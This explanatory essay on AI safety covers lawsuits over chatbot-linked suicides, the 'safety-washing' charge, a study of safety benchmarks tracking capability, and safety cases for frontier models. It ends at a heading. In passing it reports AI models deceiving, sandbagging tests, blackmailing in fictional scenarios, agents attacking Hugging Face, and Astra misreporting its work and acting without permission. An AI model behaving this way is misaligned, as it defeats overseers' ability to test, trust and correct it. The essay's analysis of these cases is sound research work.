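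In November 2026, parents sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which they allege helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide. She did not attempt suicide. Google replied that it had long shown helpline information in search and had built the same protection into its AI search features, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. If the parents' account is accurate, this was a near miss, which engineers in other industries would investigate as seriously as an accident.

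Human review on this scale would be expensive but possible. If counselors spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time staff. At $100,000 each, they would cost $500 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at a little over $13 million when it weighs new rules, so by that measure the counselors would justify their cost if they prevented about 40 deaths a year. Under the British test of gross disproportion, fewer would be enough.

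Calling the police or a parent every time would be much harder to defend. At the world average of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Even if all of them had confided in ChatGPT that week, more than 800 people would trigger an alert for each one who died. Some would face an armed officer or a violent father, and others would learn to keep quiet, whereas a counselor can ask questions before anyone calls the police or a parent.

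Parental controls also leave gaps. The original petition included five wrongful-death cases, and three of the dead were adults, whom parental controls don't cover. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the five as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The controls work only if parents think to set them up, and Mathias Habib's father said his family had never worried about ChatGPT.

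Human review can also fail. A woman who sued OpenAI as Jane Doe says that its systems flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and banned him. She says the company upheld the ban on appeal, then restored his access a day later. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that a court ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to cut him off for three weeks. The post raises the question of whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail account in the same way, and notes that the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his right to free speech.

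In a related claim, families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities about the shooter after her account was flagged for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats. OpenAI has a point, since a therapist knows the patient and sees perhaps 30 people a week. But if OpenAI has no duty to warn, its monitoring can detect a danger without reducing it.

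### Cause and benefit

OpenAI's strongest defense is that ChatGPT may not have caused the deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and a person already in danger may seek out a chatbot because of it. Since 72,000 suicides a year would be expected among users, investigators would find troubling chat logs on many phones even if ChatGPT had never made anything worse. The 33 suits therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of deaths. A one percent change in either direction would be about 720 deaths a year.

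The logs can still provide a good deal of evidence about one death, and the chatbot's role may differ even between deaths in the same family. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and lawyers for each estate sued OpenAI separately. A federal judge let both suits continue and said that whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He decided neither question.

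If a long conversation could plausibly contribute to a death, engineers can look for an easy way to interrupt it without first proving that such conversations cause deaths. They do need evidence that the interruption helps. OpenAI could introduce a handover to counselors in some regions before others and compare emergency admissions for self-harm between the regions.

The same calculation should include the benefits to other users. Someone with nobody to call may get through the night because a chatbot replied, and that benefit won't appear in any lawsuit. If a model ended every conversation at the word "suicide", that person would lose its help, and so would a nurse writing a leaflet on prevention.

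A favorable total would not be enough, though, if one group bore more of the harm. Koopman and Widen make this point about cars that save drivers but kill more pedestrians. Early airbags in American cars saved thousands of adults but killed more than 100 children. Regulators kept the airbags and required designs that inflate less forcefully or switch off for small passengers. If ChatGPT comforts many adults but endangers a few teenagers, OpenAI could likewise change what it offers teenagers.

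Eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This approach may avoid some of the argument about causes. The cases may depend partly on what an ordinary parent takes "safety" to mean. "We felt that our son is totally safe," Mathias Habib's father said.

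## The charge of safety-washing and a study of safety benchmarks

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of making unfounded claims of safety. Critics call such claims safety-washing, a term they use for two different accusations. Some mean that developers present gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. Others mean that developers borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering, implying an assurance that nobody has given. Researchers can test the first accusation by comparing benchmark scores across many models. The second depends on how readers understand the vocabulary and what companies gain from using it, and there is much less evidence about either.

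### Where the word came from

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means misleading people into thinking that a company or product is good for the environment. An early example of greenwashing was hotels asking guests to reuse towels to help the environment, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. At least one person who worked on AI ethics remembers hearing "safety-washing" in 2018, and it caught on around 2022 among people who feared that advanced AI could kill everyone.

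*beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority, when this isn't true. For example, a company might set up a safety team but give it little power, or talk about "safety" when it means avoiding biased and hateful output.

One commenter disagreed with the example about bias. The commenter argued that an oil company's carbon emissions are public, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the term "safety-washing" to attack those who prefer a different approach. A researcher who prevents harm from today's systems is making AI safer and might still be accused of it.

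The meaning of "safety-washing" is still shifting. In 2026, *Safety Washing* used the term to mean that current tests systematically overestimate how safe language models are. By that definition, a laboratory could be safety-washing if it honestly reported the results of tests that were too easy.

### A score for general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the accusation about ability. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. They count a technique as progress in safety only if it improves safety more than it improves a model's other properties, so they checked whether scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, simply rise with general ability.

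They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. After rescaling the tests to the same average and spread, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. A model's weighted total is its capability score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 percent when the two orders match, about zero when they are unrelated, and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other.

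Suppose five models take two tests of ability and two safety tests.

| Model | Math | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 57 | −2.8 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 45 | 61 | −1.4 | 52 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 0 | 48 | 90 |
| D | 55 | 83 | 1.8 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 65 | 79 | 2.4 | 71 | 75 |

The average is 50 in math and 70 in reading, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 in both. Model A is 15 points below average in math and 13 below in reading, so its rescaled scores are −1.5 and −1.3, which add up to −2.8. (When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the method gives them equal weight, so adding the rescaled scores puts the models in the right order.)

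The truthfulness test ranks the models in almost the same order as the capability score. Only B and C swap places, so each differs by one rank, and the squared differences add up to 2. With five models, Spearman's formula divides that sum by 20 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9, or 90 percent. For resistance to jailbreaks, the squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is −10 percent.

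If a company replaced model A with model E and announced that truthfulness had risen from 40 to 71, the rise would show little beyond E's greater capability. A similar rise in resistance to jailbreaks would suggest that the developers had done something more specific.

### Which safety tests track ability

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by looking at the ability tests, which had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

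| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on how people could supervise AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language problems chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
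| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
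| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track a model's capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common measures of alignment, and people tend to prefer the replies of more capable models, so a developer can improve its "alignment" scores by training a bigger model. The amount of computing used in training predicted MT-Bench scores about as well as a model's capability score did.

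A strong negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. This is almost automatic for WMDP, a knowledge test with the score reversed. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because the families suing over chatbot deaths blame ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the refusal tests that laboratories rely on. When testers made harmful requests without a jailbreak, the correlation between ability and safe behavior was only −18.2 percent in chat models, compared with −65.5 percent in base models, which have not yet had chat training. This is probably because more capable base models give better answers to harmful and harmless requests alike, and chat training then teaches some models to refuse more reliably than others.

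The scoring method can matter as much as the benchmark. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, the correlation was 81.2 percent. When models wrote their own answers and were scored only on truthfulness, it fell to 32.8 percent, because a model can be truthful by answering "I have no comment". When Ren and colleagues also required the answers to be informative, it rose to 72.9 percent.

They found a similar problem with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated dose tool would help the hospital, since pharmacists could concentrate on the doses it reported with low confidence. Suppose one model reports 90 percent confidence in each answer and is right 90 percent of the time, while another reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model does better on the Brier score,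 which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and the two models score 0.09 and 0.24. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

Ren and colleagues also give an example of a developer misusing a benchmark. BBQ, a test of bias, has one set of questions that a model can't answer from the text and another set that it can. The answerable questions test reading comprehension, and scores on them have a 76.8 percent correlation with ability. BBQ's designers included these questions for comparison, but Google reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

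The study covers only openly available models from 2024 or earlier, with half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Across such a wide range, differences in ability are likely to dominate the scores on many tests. The correlations might be much lower among the most capable models, which differ less in ability. Eight of the 26 models also belong to one family, Qwen 1.5. Even if the 26 were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40 percent would be compatible with a true one from about zero to 70 percent, so the line between "low" and "high" is rough. A measured correlation of 82 percent would still imply a true one above 60 percent.

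A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

### Newer models and other tests

Two studies from 2026 looked at related questions with more recent models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They reasoned that two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and more similarly than tests of different things do.

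Safety benchmarks with the same label often failed this check. Some of the tests may be faulty, or their designers may have meant different things by a word such as "bias". Some tests agreed more closely with tests in the same format, such as multiple choice, than with tests on the same subject. A buyer who compares two companies' "bias scores" may therefore be comparing different things.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias, which agrees with the warning about BBQ from two years earlier. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. This reporting is the best evidence for the accusation about ability because it concerns what companies tell the public now, though they may report BBQ only because others do.

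*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and marks each record safe or unsafe. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe one and is right 52.7 percent of the time. R-Judge's main score combines these two figures, which gives the program 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

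Whether R-Judge tracks ability depends on which score is used. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 71 percent with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 16 percent.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, the correlation between recognizing safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, was −64 percent, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, it was 2 percent. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50 percent, positive or negative.

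In this study, models that knew more completed more customer-service tasks but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios.

### When a more capable model is safer

The obvious objection to *Safetywashing* is that some gains in ability make people safer. The braking system SMIRK recognizes pedestrians, which is a general skill in computer vision. If its developers gave it a better network that missed fewer pedestrians, people would be less likely to be run over, whether the improvement counted as ability or safety.

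The hospital's dose tool is similar. Suppose a more capable model misplaces the decimal point a tenth as often. If the pharmacists still catch 19 of every 20 errors, a wrong dose reaches a patient about every 11 years instead of every 400 days. An engineer would welcome this improvement wherever it came from.

The engineer would also consider that the pharmacists may check less carefully after years of seeing hardly any errors. If they start catching only half of the errors, a wrong dose will again reach a patient every 400 days, erasing the benefit of the better model. A benchmark run on the model alone would not measure this change.

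Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. They argue that researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve, and that companies shouldn't describe ordinary progress as safety work. This is sensible advice about research and credit, but a method for deciding who deserves credit can't establish whether a hospital's dosing tool is safe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety more broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A project to reduce dosing errors would qualify even if it worked by improving the model's arithmetic. They object both to limiting the field to future catastrophes and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering.

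Their definition helps with the dose tool but not with a company's claim that its new model is "safer". The same increase in ability that helps a model avoid misconceptions also gives it more knowledge useful for weapons. The claim might be true for the hospital and false for a country worried about biological attacks, so the company has to specify which use and which harm it means.

### Safety revisionism

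The accusation about vocabulary comes mainly from safety engineers. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on the hazard analysis of Codex at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace safety engineering's terms and methods with vaguer ones. The AI Now Institute's summary describes the replacements as ill-defined measures of "capabilities" or "alignment". Khlaaf and West focus on military use, but their argument applies more widely.

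It starts from the idea that alignment concerns the goals people intend, but a system can do harm by pursuing exactly those goals. Suppose a hospital asks a model to free up beds as quickly as possible, and a patient dies after being sent home too early. The system was unsafe even though the model followed its instructions.

Khlaaf and West also argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that safety depends on the setting. They point out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for vehicles in general. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe, who had earlier criticized researchers for concentrating on a system's mathematical core, similarly argues that designers can build safety into whole systems but never solely into models. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

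Khlaaf and West think the looser usage does harm in two ways. Officials who hear familiar terms may believe an AI system meets established standards and approve it when it has only "a veneer of safety". The usage also makes safety easier to dismiss, and they cite US Vice President JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future but that reliable power plants would help. But power plants are reliable partly because engineers have worked on their safety for decades. Vance may just have disliked regulation, though, in which case clearer terms would not have changed his mind.

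The argument about setting is the strongest part of their case. The contrast between intention and harm is weaker, because people usually intend more than their instructions state. The hospital wanted free beds, but it also wanted its patients to live, so many alignment researchers would say that the model had failed to do what the hospital intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda for the field, treated unwanted side effects of this kind as a central problem.

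The weakness is more in how developers measure alignment. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena give high scores to replies that people like, but people can like a harmful reply, as a bed manager might well like the plan that killed the patient. Ren and colleagues' results support Khlaaf and West on this point, since these scores mostly rise with general ability and measure harm poorly.

Khlaaf and West also overstate the separation when they write that measures of alignment and capability are "simply not concerned" with hazards from a system's intended purpose. OpenAI grades its chatbot's replies in conversations about suicide, where a reply could contribute to a death during the chatbot's normal use. An engineer could also list misalignment among the causes of a hazard, as SMIRK's engineers did with errors in recognizing pedestrians. Khlaaf and West treat fears about models acting on their own as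 speculation, but those fears are harder to dismiss after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack also supports Khlaaf and West's demand that companies analyze the whole system.

### What a charge of co-option needs

Critics who say AI developers have co-opted the word "safety" for their own purposes would need evidence that its meaning changed, that the change misled someone and that the developers benefited. If they also allege deliberate deception, they would need evidence of intent.

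The difference in meaning doesn't by itself show that AI developers took the word from engineers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. *Concrete Problems* then turned such worries into technical questions, such as how to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward or how to supervise it when checking all its work is impractical. These researchers had their own subject, and "safety" is an ordinary English word, not a term exclusive to engineers. Its meaning could also have widened gradually without anyone planning it, as happens in concept creep.

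The critics' argument is stronger when the borrowed term is technical. Engineers gave "safety case" a precise meaning long before AI laboratories adopted it, and much of its value to a laboratory comes from its record in other industries. Khlaaf and West also note that AI developers compare the dangers of their technology with those of nuclear energy. A company that makes this comparison invites people to expect it to meet the nuclear industry's standards.

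A company that looks responsible may attract customers and face less pressure from regulators. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety-washing is encouraged by public relations, competition for grants, and a habit of labeling anything a safety team publishes as safety research, but they don't measure how much each contributes. The safety label can also hurt a company. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra required stronger safeguards and brought publicity that few companies would want.

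The least supported part of the safety-washing charge is that companies do it deliberately. Khlaaf and West write that developers weaken engineering principles "purposely or inadvertently", and Ren and colleagues also say that people may exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" without meaning to. The evidence supports the narrower charge that companies sometimes take credit for safety improvements that came from general ability, and that they use technical terms without the methods that gave those terms their authority.

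That charge could be serious even if no one meant to deceive. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission considers whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't need to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

AI developers can reply that they define their terms openly. OpenAI's framework gives its threshold for severe harm in deaths and dollars, and system cards usually explain what each test measured. A careful reader would know that a refusal rate does not measure whether a model gets drug doses right. But few parents or hospital buyers read long technical reports, and they often see the word "safe" without its definition. ISO/IEC advised against the term "safety helmet" for a similar reason, even though a helmet is a much simpler product than an AI model.

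The most important gap in the evidence is whether anyone has actually been misled. Khlaaf and West say that borrowed terms can mislead the officials responsible for managing risk, but they don't identify an official who approved a system because of such terms. Mathias Habib's father trusted ChatGPT, but his remark about feeling safe doesn't show what gave him that confidence.

Researchers could test this cheaply by giving 200 hospital buyers the same report on a model's refusals, titled "safety evaluation" on half the copies and "refusal evaluation" on the rest, and asking whether the model was ready to suggest drug doses. If 40 of the 100 buyers who saw "safety" said yes, compared with 20 of the other 100, the word alone would have misled about one in five.

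## Safety cases, a method borrowed from engineering

Since 2024, AI researchers have been trying to work out what a safety case would look like for a general-purpose model. A safety case is the kind of written argument that SMIRK's developers made for their braking system. The term comes with specific obligations, so it is fairly easy to check which ones AI developers adopted along with the term.

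*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, sometimes after disasters. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and in 1992 Britain began to require safety cases for offshore platforms.

A regulator that relies on fixed rules has to anticipate the dangers. With a safety case, the operator, who usually knows the plant better, has to explain what could go wrong and why the precautions are good enough. The regulator then looks for gaps in that argument.

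### A safety case in four lines

Here is a very short safety case for the hospital's dose tool. It assumes that half of the model's decimal errors make the dose ten times too large.

- Claim: On the adult wards, the tool will cause a tenfold overdose less than once in 100 years.
- Argument: The model suggests such a dose about every 40 days. A separate program fails to block one in 100 of them, and pharmacists miss one in 20 of those that get past the program. One therefore reaches a patient about every 219 years.
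- Evidence: The model's errors on 200,000 past prescriptions, a test of the program on 5,000 wrong doses, and a year's record of the pharmacists' corrections.
- Defined use: Adult wards that order 500 doses a day, with weights in kilograms, a pharmacist on duty and the current version of the model.

The weakest step is in the argument, which multiplies the three figures. This works only if pharmacists are as good at catching the doses that get past the program as they are at catching other errors. But a drug missing from the program's list of maximum doses is probably rare, and the pharmacist may not know it well either. If pharmacists miss half of these doses, an overdose reaches a patient about every 22 years, and the claim is false even if the evidence is accurate.

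The last line determines when the case stops being valid. If the supplier installs a new version of the model, the hospital has to measure the error rate again. Engineers are therefore supposed to start a safety case during design and update it until they retire the system.

Real cases can be very long. Engineers often draw them as trees in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and references to test results and other data at the bottom. In 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

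A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that its safety case was based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He criticized the result as "paper safety". One remedy, which Khlaaf and West mention, is to write down "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false, such as the rare drug in the hospital's case, and answer each of them.

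### Safety cases for frontier models

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues present one of the first detailed proposals for safety cases for AI. They ask developers to define the AI system and its setting, list the outcomes they consider unacceptable, and show that the system is very unlikely to cause any of them. They focus on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

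Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety cases could be useful both to companies that regulate themselves and to governments. The British government's AI Security Institute has researched safety cases, and its researchers have helped write several "sketches" and "templates", which outline arguments a developer might one day make and often mark the gaps. Google DeepMind and Anthropic added safety cases to their frameworks.

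Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument:

- Inability: The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its users tried.
- Control: The model might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: The model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
- Deference: People can no longer judge the model themselves, but AI advisers with a good record say that it is safe.

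Developers would rely more on the later types as models became more capable. The last type would trouble a safety engineer, because the adviser would first need a convincing safety case of its own.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an attempt at the third type, for a model that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. Its developers train the model in debates that are meant to reward honesty. They would then have to show that the model has become good at debating, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its job can tolerate some errors. The last claim depends on the job rather than the model, so it would be familiar to a safety engineer.

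### The argument from inability

Developers have used the inability argument most. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cyberattacks. The developer first describes how the model might increase the danger, for example by helping an unskilled person break into a company's network. It then chooses test tasks that represent the hard parts of such an attack, and decides what tools and how much time the model gets. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it could not seriously help with a real attack.

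Each step can fail. The developer may overlook a form of attack, choose tasks harder than those a criminal would need the model to do, or run too few tests. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts at a certain kind of attack. It has about a one in five chance of failing 30 independent tests in a row, which might lead its developer to conclude that it lacks the ability. A criminal who let it try 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Developers can reduce this problem by testing tasks clearly easier than a real attack, since a model that fails those is unlikely to carry out the attack.

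The argument also assumes that the tests show the model's full ability. A model that recognized a test and failed on purpose would look harmless, so a developer who suspects this needs separate evidence about the model's honesty.

Some developers can no longer make the inability argument. OpenAI has concluded that Astra can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems, so a safety case for Astra would have to rely on the second or third type of argument. Anthropic can still make the inability argument for Claude Opus 5.5 about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not about known ones.

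### Who decides what is safe enough

Khlaaf and West object mainly that a safety case can show that a system meets a limit but cannot set the limit. In the hospital's case, the claimed limit is one overdose in 100 years, and the predicted rate is one in 219 years. The tool would still have passed if the supplier had calculated that rate first and then chosen a limit of one in 200 years, but almost any tool would pass if its supplier could choose the limit after doing the calculation.

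They trace the proper order to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought matched the risks people accept in daily life. He believed that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk and let others decide how much to accept.

Khlaaf and West found the order reversed in an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, where the target for safeguards was "set based on a safety case" instead of being set first. They also criticize a proposed claim that models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" for not defining the term or giving a probability. Google's current framework is closer to engineering practice on the first point, since the safety case now supports an estimate of the remaining risk. Google still decides whether that risk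 is acceptable.

But engineering practice is less clear-cut than Khlaaf and West suggest. UL 4600 lets the developer of an autonomous vehicle define acceptable risk, and British law often gives no figure either. In both systems an outsider can challenge the company's judgment of what is acceptable, and a British regulator or court can overrule it. The AI frameworks also let a company propose its own limit, but their greater weakness is that nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

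Catastrophes make limits even harder to set. In a longer version of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity and the risk would both seem infinite. The British test of what is reasonably practicable, which they suggest as a solution, doesn't solve this problem by itself. No precaution is disproportionate to an infinite risk, so the developer could never release anything.

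The test works if someone gives the loss a finite value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths. At the $13 million per death that the US Department of Transportation uses, removing that chance would be worth about $100 billion. Many people would value humanity's survival far more highly, which is a good reason not to let a company's risk team choose the value.

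### Tests at release

Feakins and colleagues complain instead that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case but mostly use it to justify a decision at the end of development. The developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and writes an argument that the model can be released. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that they were concentrating on deployment decisions, though they thought developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training.

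Aerospace engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, but their safety case also relies on the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. For an AI model, comparable decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the method. They point out that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim. Such an argument matters because, in the hospital's case, all three pieces of evidence could be accurate and still support two very different rates of overdose.

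Clymer and colleagues also suggested writing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. Risk cases may still be a good idea, because a developer has strong reasons to release its model. A second team assigned to find the flaws could have helped with the Nimrod.

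OpenAI's experience supports the complaint about tests at release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and improved its monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. A safety case based only on the original tests would have missed these failures.

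But release tests can work. In September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Astra was less honest about what it had done and sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

The comparison with aerospace is also limited. An engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can calculate from a model's training plan whether the model will be able to hack into a bank. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests than one for a wing does, and a list of the developer's careful decisions does not show that they worked.

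### The worked case

Feakins and colleagues drew up a partial safety case to show the approach they would prefer. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. Under that claim they list two hazardous events as examples, and a full case would list more. The first is a model giving out information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

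For each event, the developer has to argue that it has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterward.

| Hazardous event | Controls | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information about weapons | Remove such information from the training data, train the model to withhold what it has still learned, and monitor its output after release | The percentage drop in harmful output compared with earlier models, and results for the later controls |
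| Deceptive alignment | Train the model so that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, examine its internal workings for signs that it knows it is being tested, and monitor its reasoning after release | The percentage improvement in the reasoning, how often the model seemed to recognize a test, and how well the monitoring agrees with human reviewers |

The tree of claims is a clear improvement on a single round of tests because a developer can use it to find which claims to revisit when something goes wrong. Suppose filters remove most of the weapons material from the training data, but monitors later catch the model giving out details of a nerve agent. Either the material got past the filters, or the model worked out the answer from ordinary chemistry, in which case better filters won't help much.

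In writing the case, the developer must also choose between two definitions of deceptive alignment. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, uses the term for a model that has the wrong goals and strategically deceives people to achieve them. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger uses it for a model that behaves well in training because it is trying to look aligned. A model could meet the first definition without the second, for instance if it began to deceive people only after its release. Its behavior in training would then be weak evidence of whether it is dangerous.

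The example is weaker against Khlaaf and West's objection. All the figures are blanks, such as "X%", and the main claim gives no probability. Most of the blanks are for comparisons, not levels of risk. If a new model gives harmful answers 90 percent less often than the last one, the number might have fallen from ten a year to one, or from 10,000 to 1,000. The operating context is also blank, so a developer could fill in "general use" and leave the case without a defined setting.

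Some of the evidence would be hard to interpret even with the missing figures. If a model rarely shows signs of detecting that it is in a test, it may not detect the test, or it may be good at hiding the signs. Feakins and colleagues present the case as an illustration, so it is fair to leave figures out, but the case would need them before it could justify releasing a model.

They also give an example of accepting a remaining risk. A developer trains a model on people's ratings of its replies, partly to stop it from giving out weapons information. This training can make a model more inclined to agree with its users, as the families suing over chatbot deaths say ChatGPT was, and the developer may decide to accept that risk. It would fall mostly on the model's users, some of whom are children.

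### The BIG Argument

Habli and colleagues had already proposed a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical questions, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical arguments, so that a reader can trace one to the other. A grounded case follows established engineering practice, which includes judging a system in its context and demanding more evidence where the risk is greater.

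Habli and colleagues intend the approach to cover both narrow systems, such as SMIRK, and systems built on general-purpose models. The argument about the model becomes one part of the safety case for the whole system. For the dose tool, the laboratory could supply evidence about the model's errors, and the hospital would add evidence about the blocking program, the pharmacists and the source of the patients' weights.

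This approach answers the objection about context better than the worked case does, because it begins with a system that has an intended use. It helps less with a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. The developer would still have to decide which uses to put in the case, and a balanced treatment would add privacy and fairness to an already long list. The approach gives the people affected a better chance to see which risks the developer has traded against one another, which they need to know before they can object, but it does not set a limit on risk.

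### OpenAI's proposal for training

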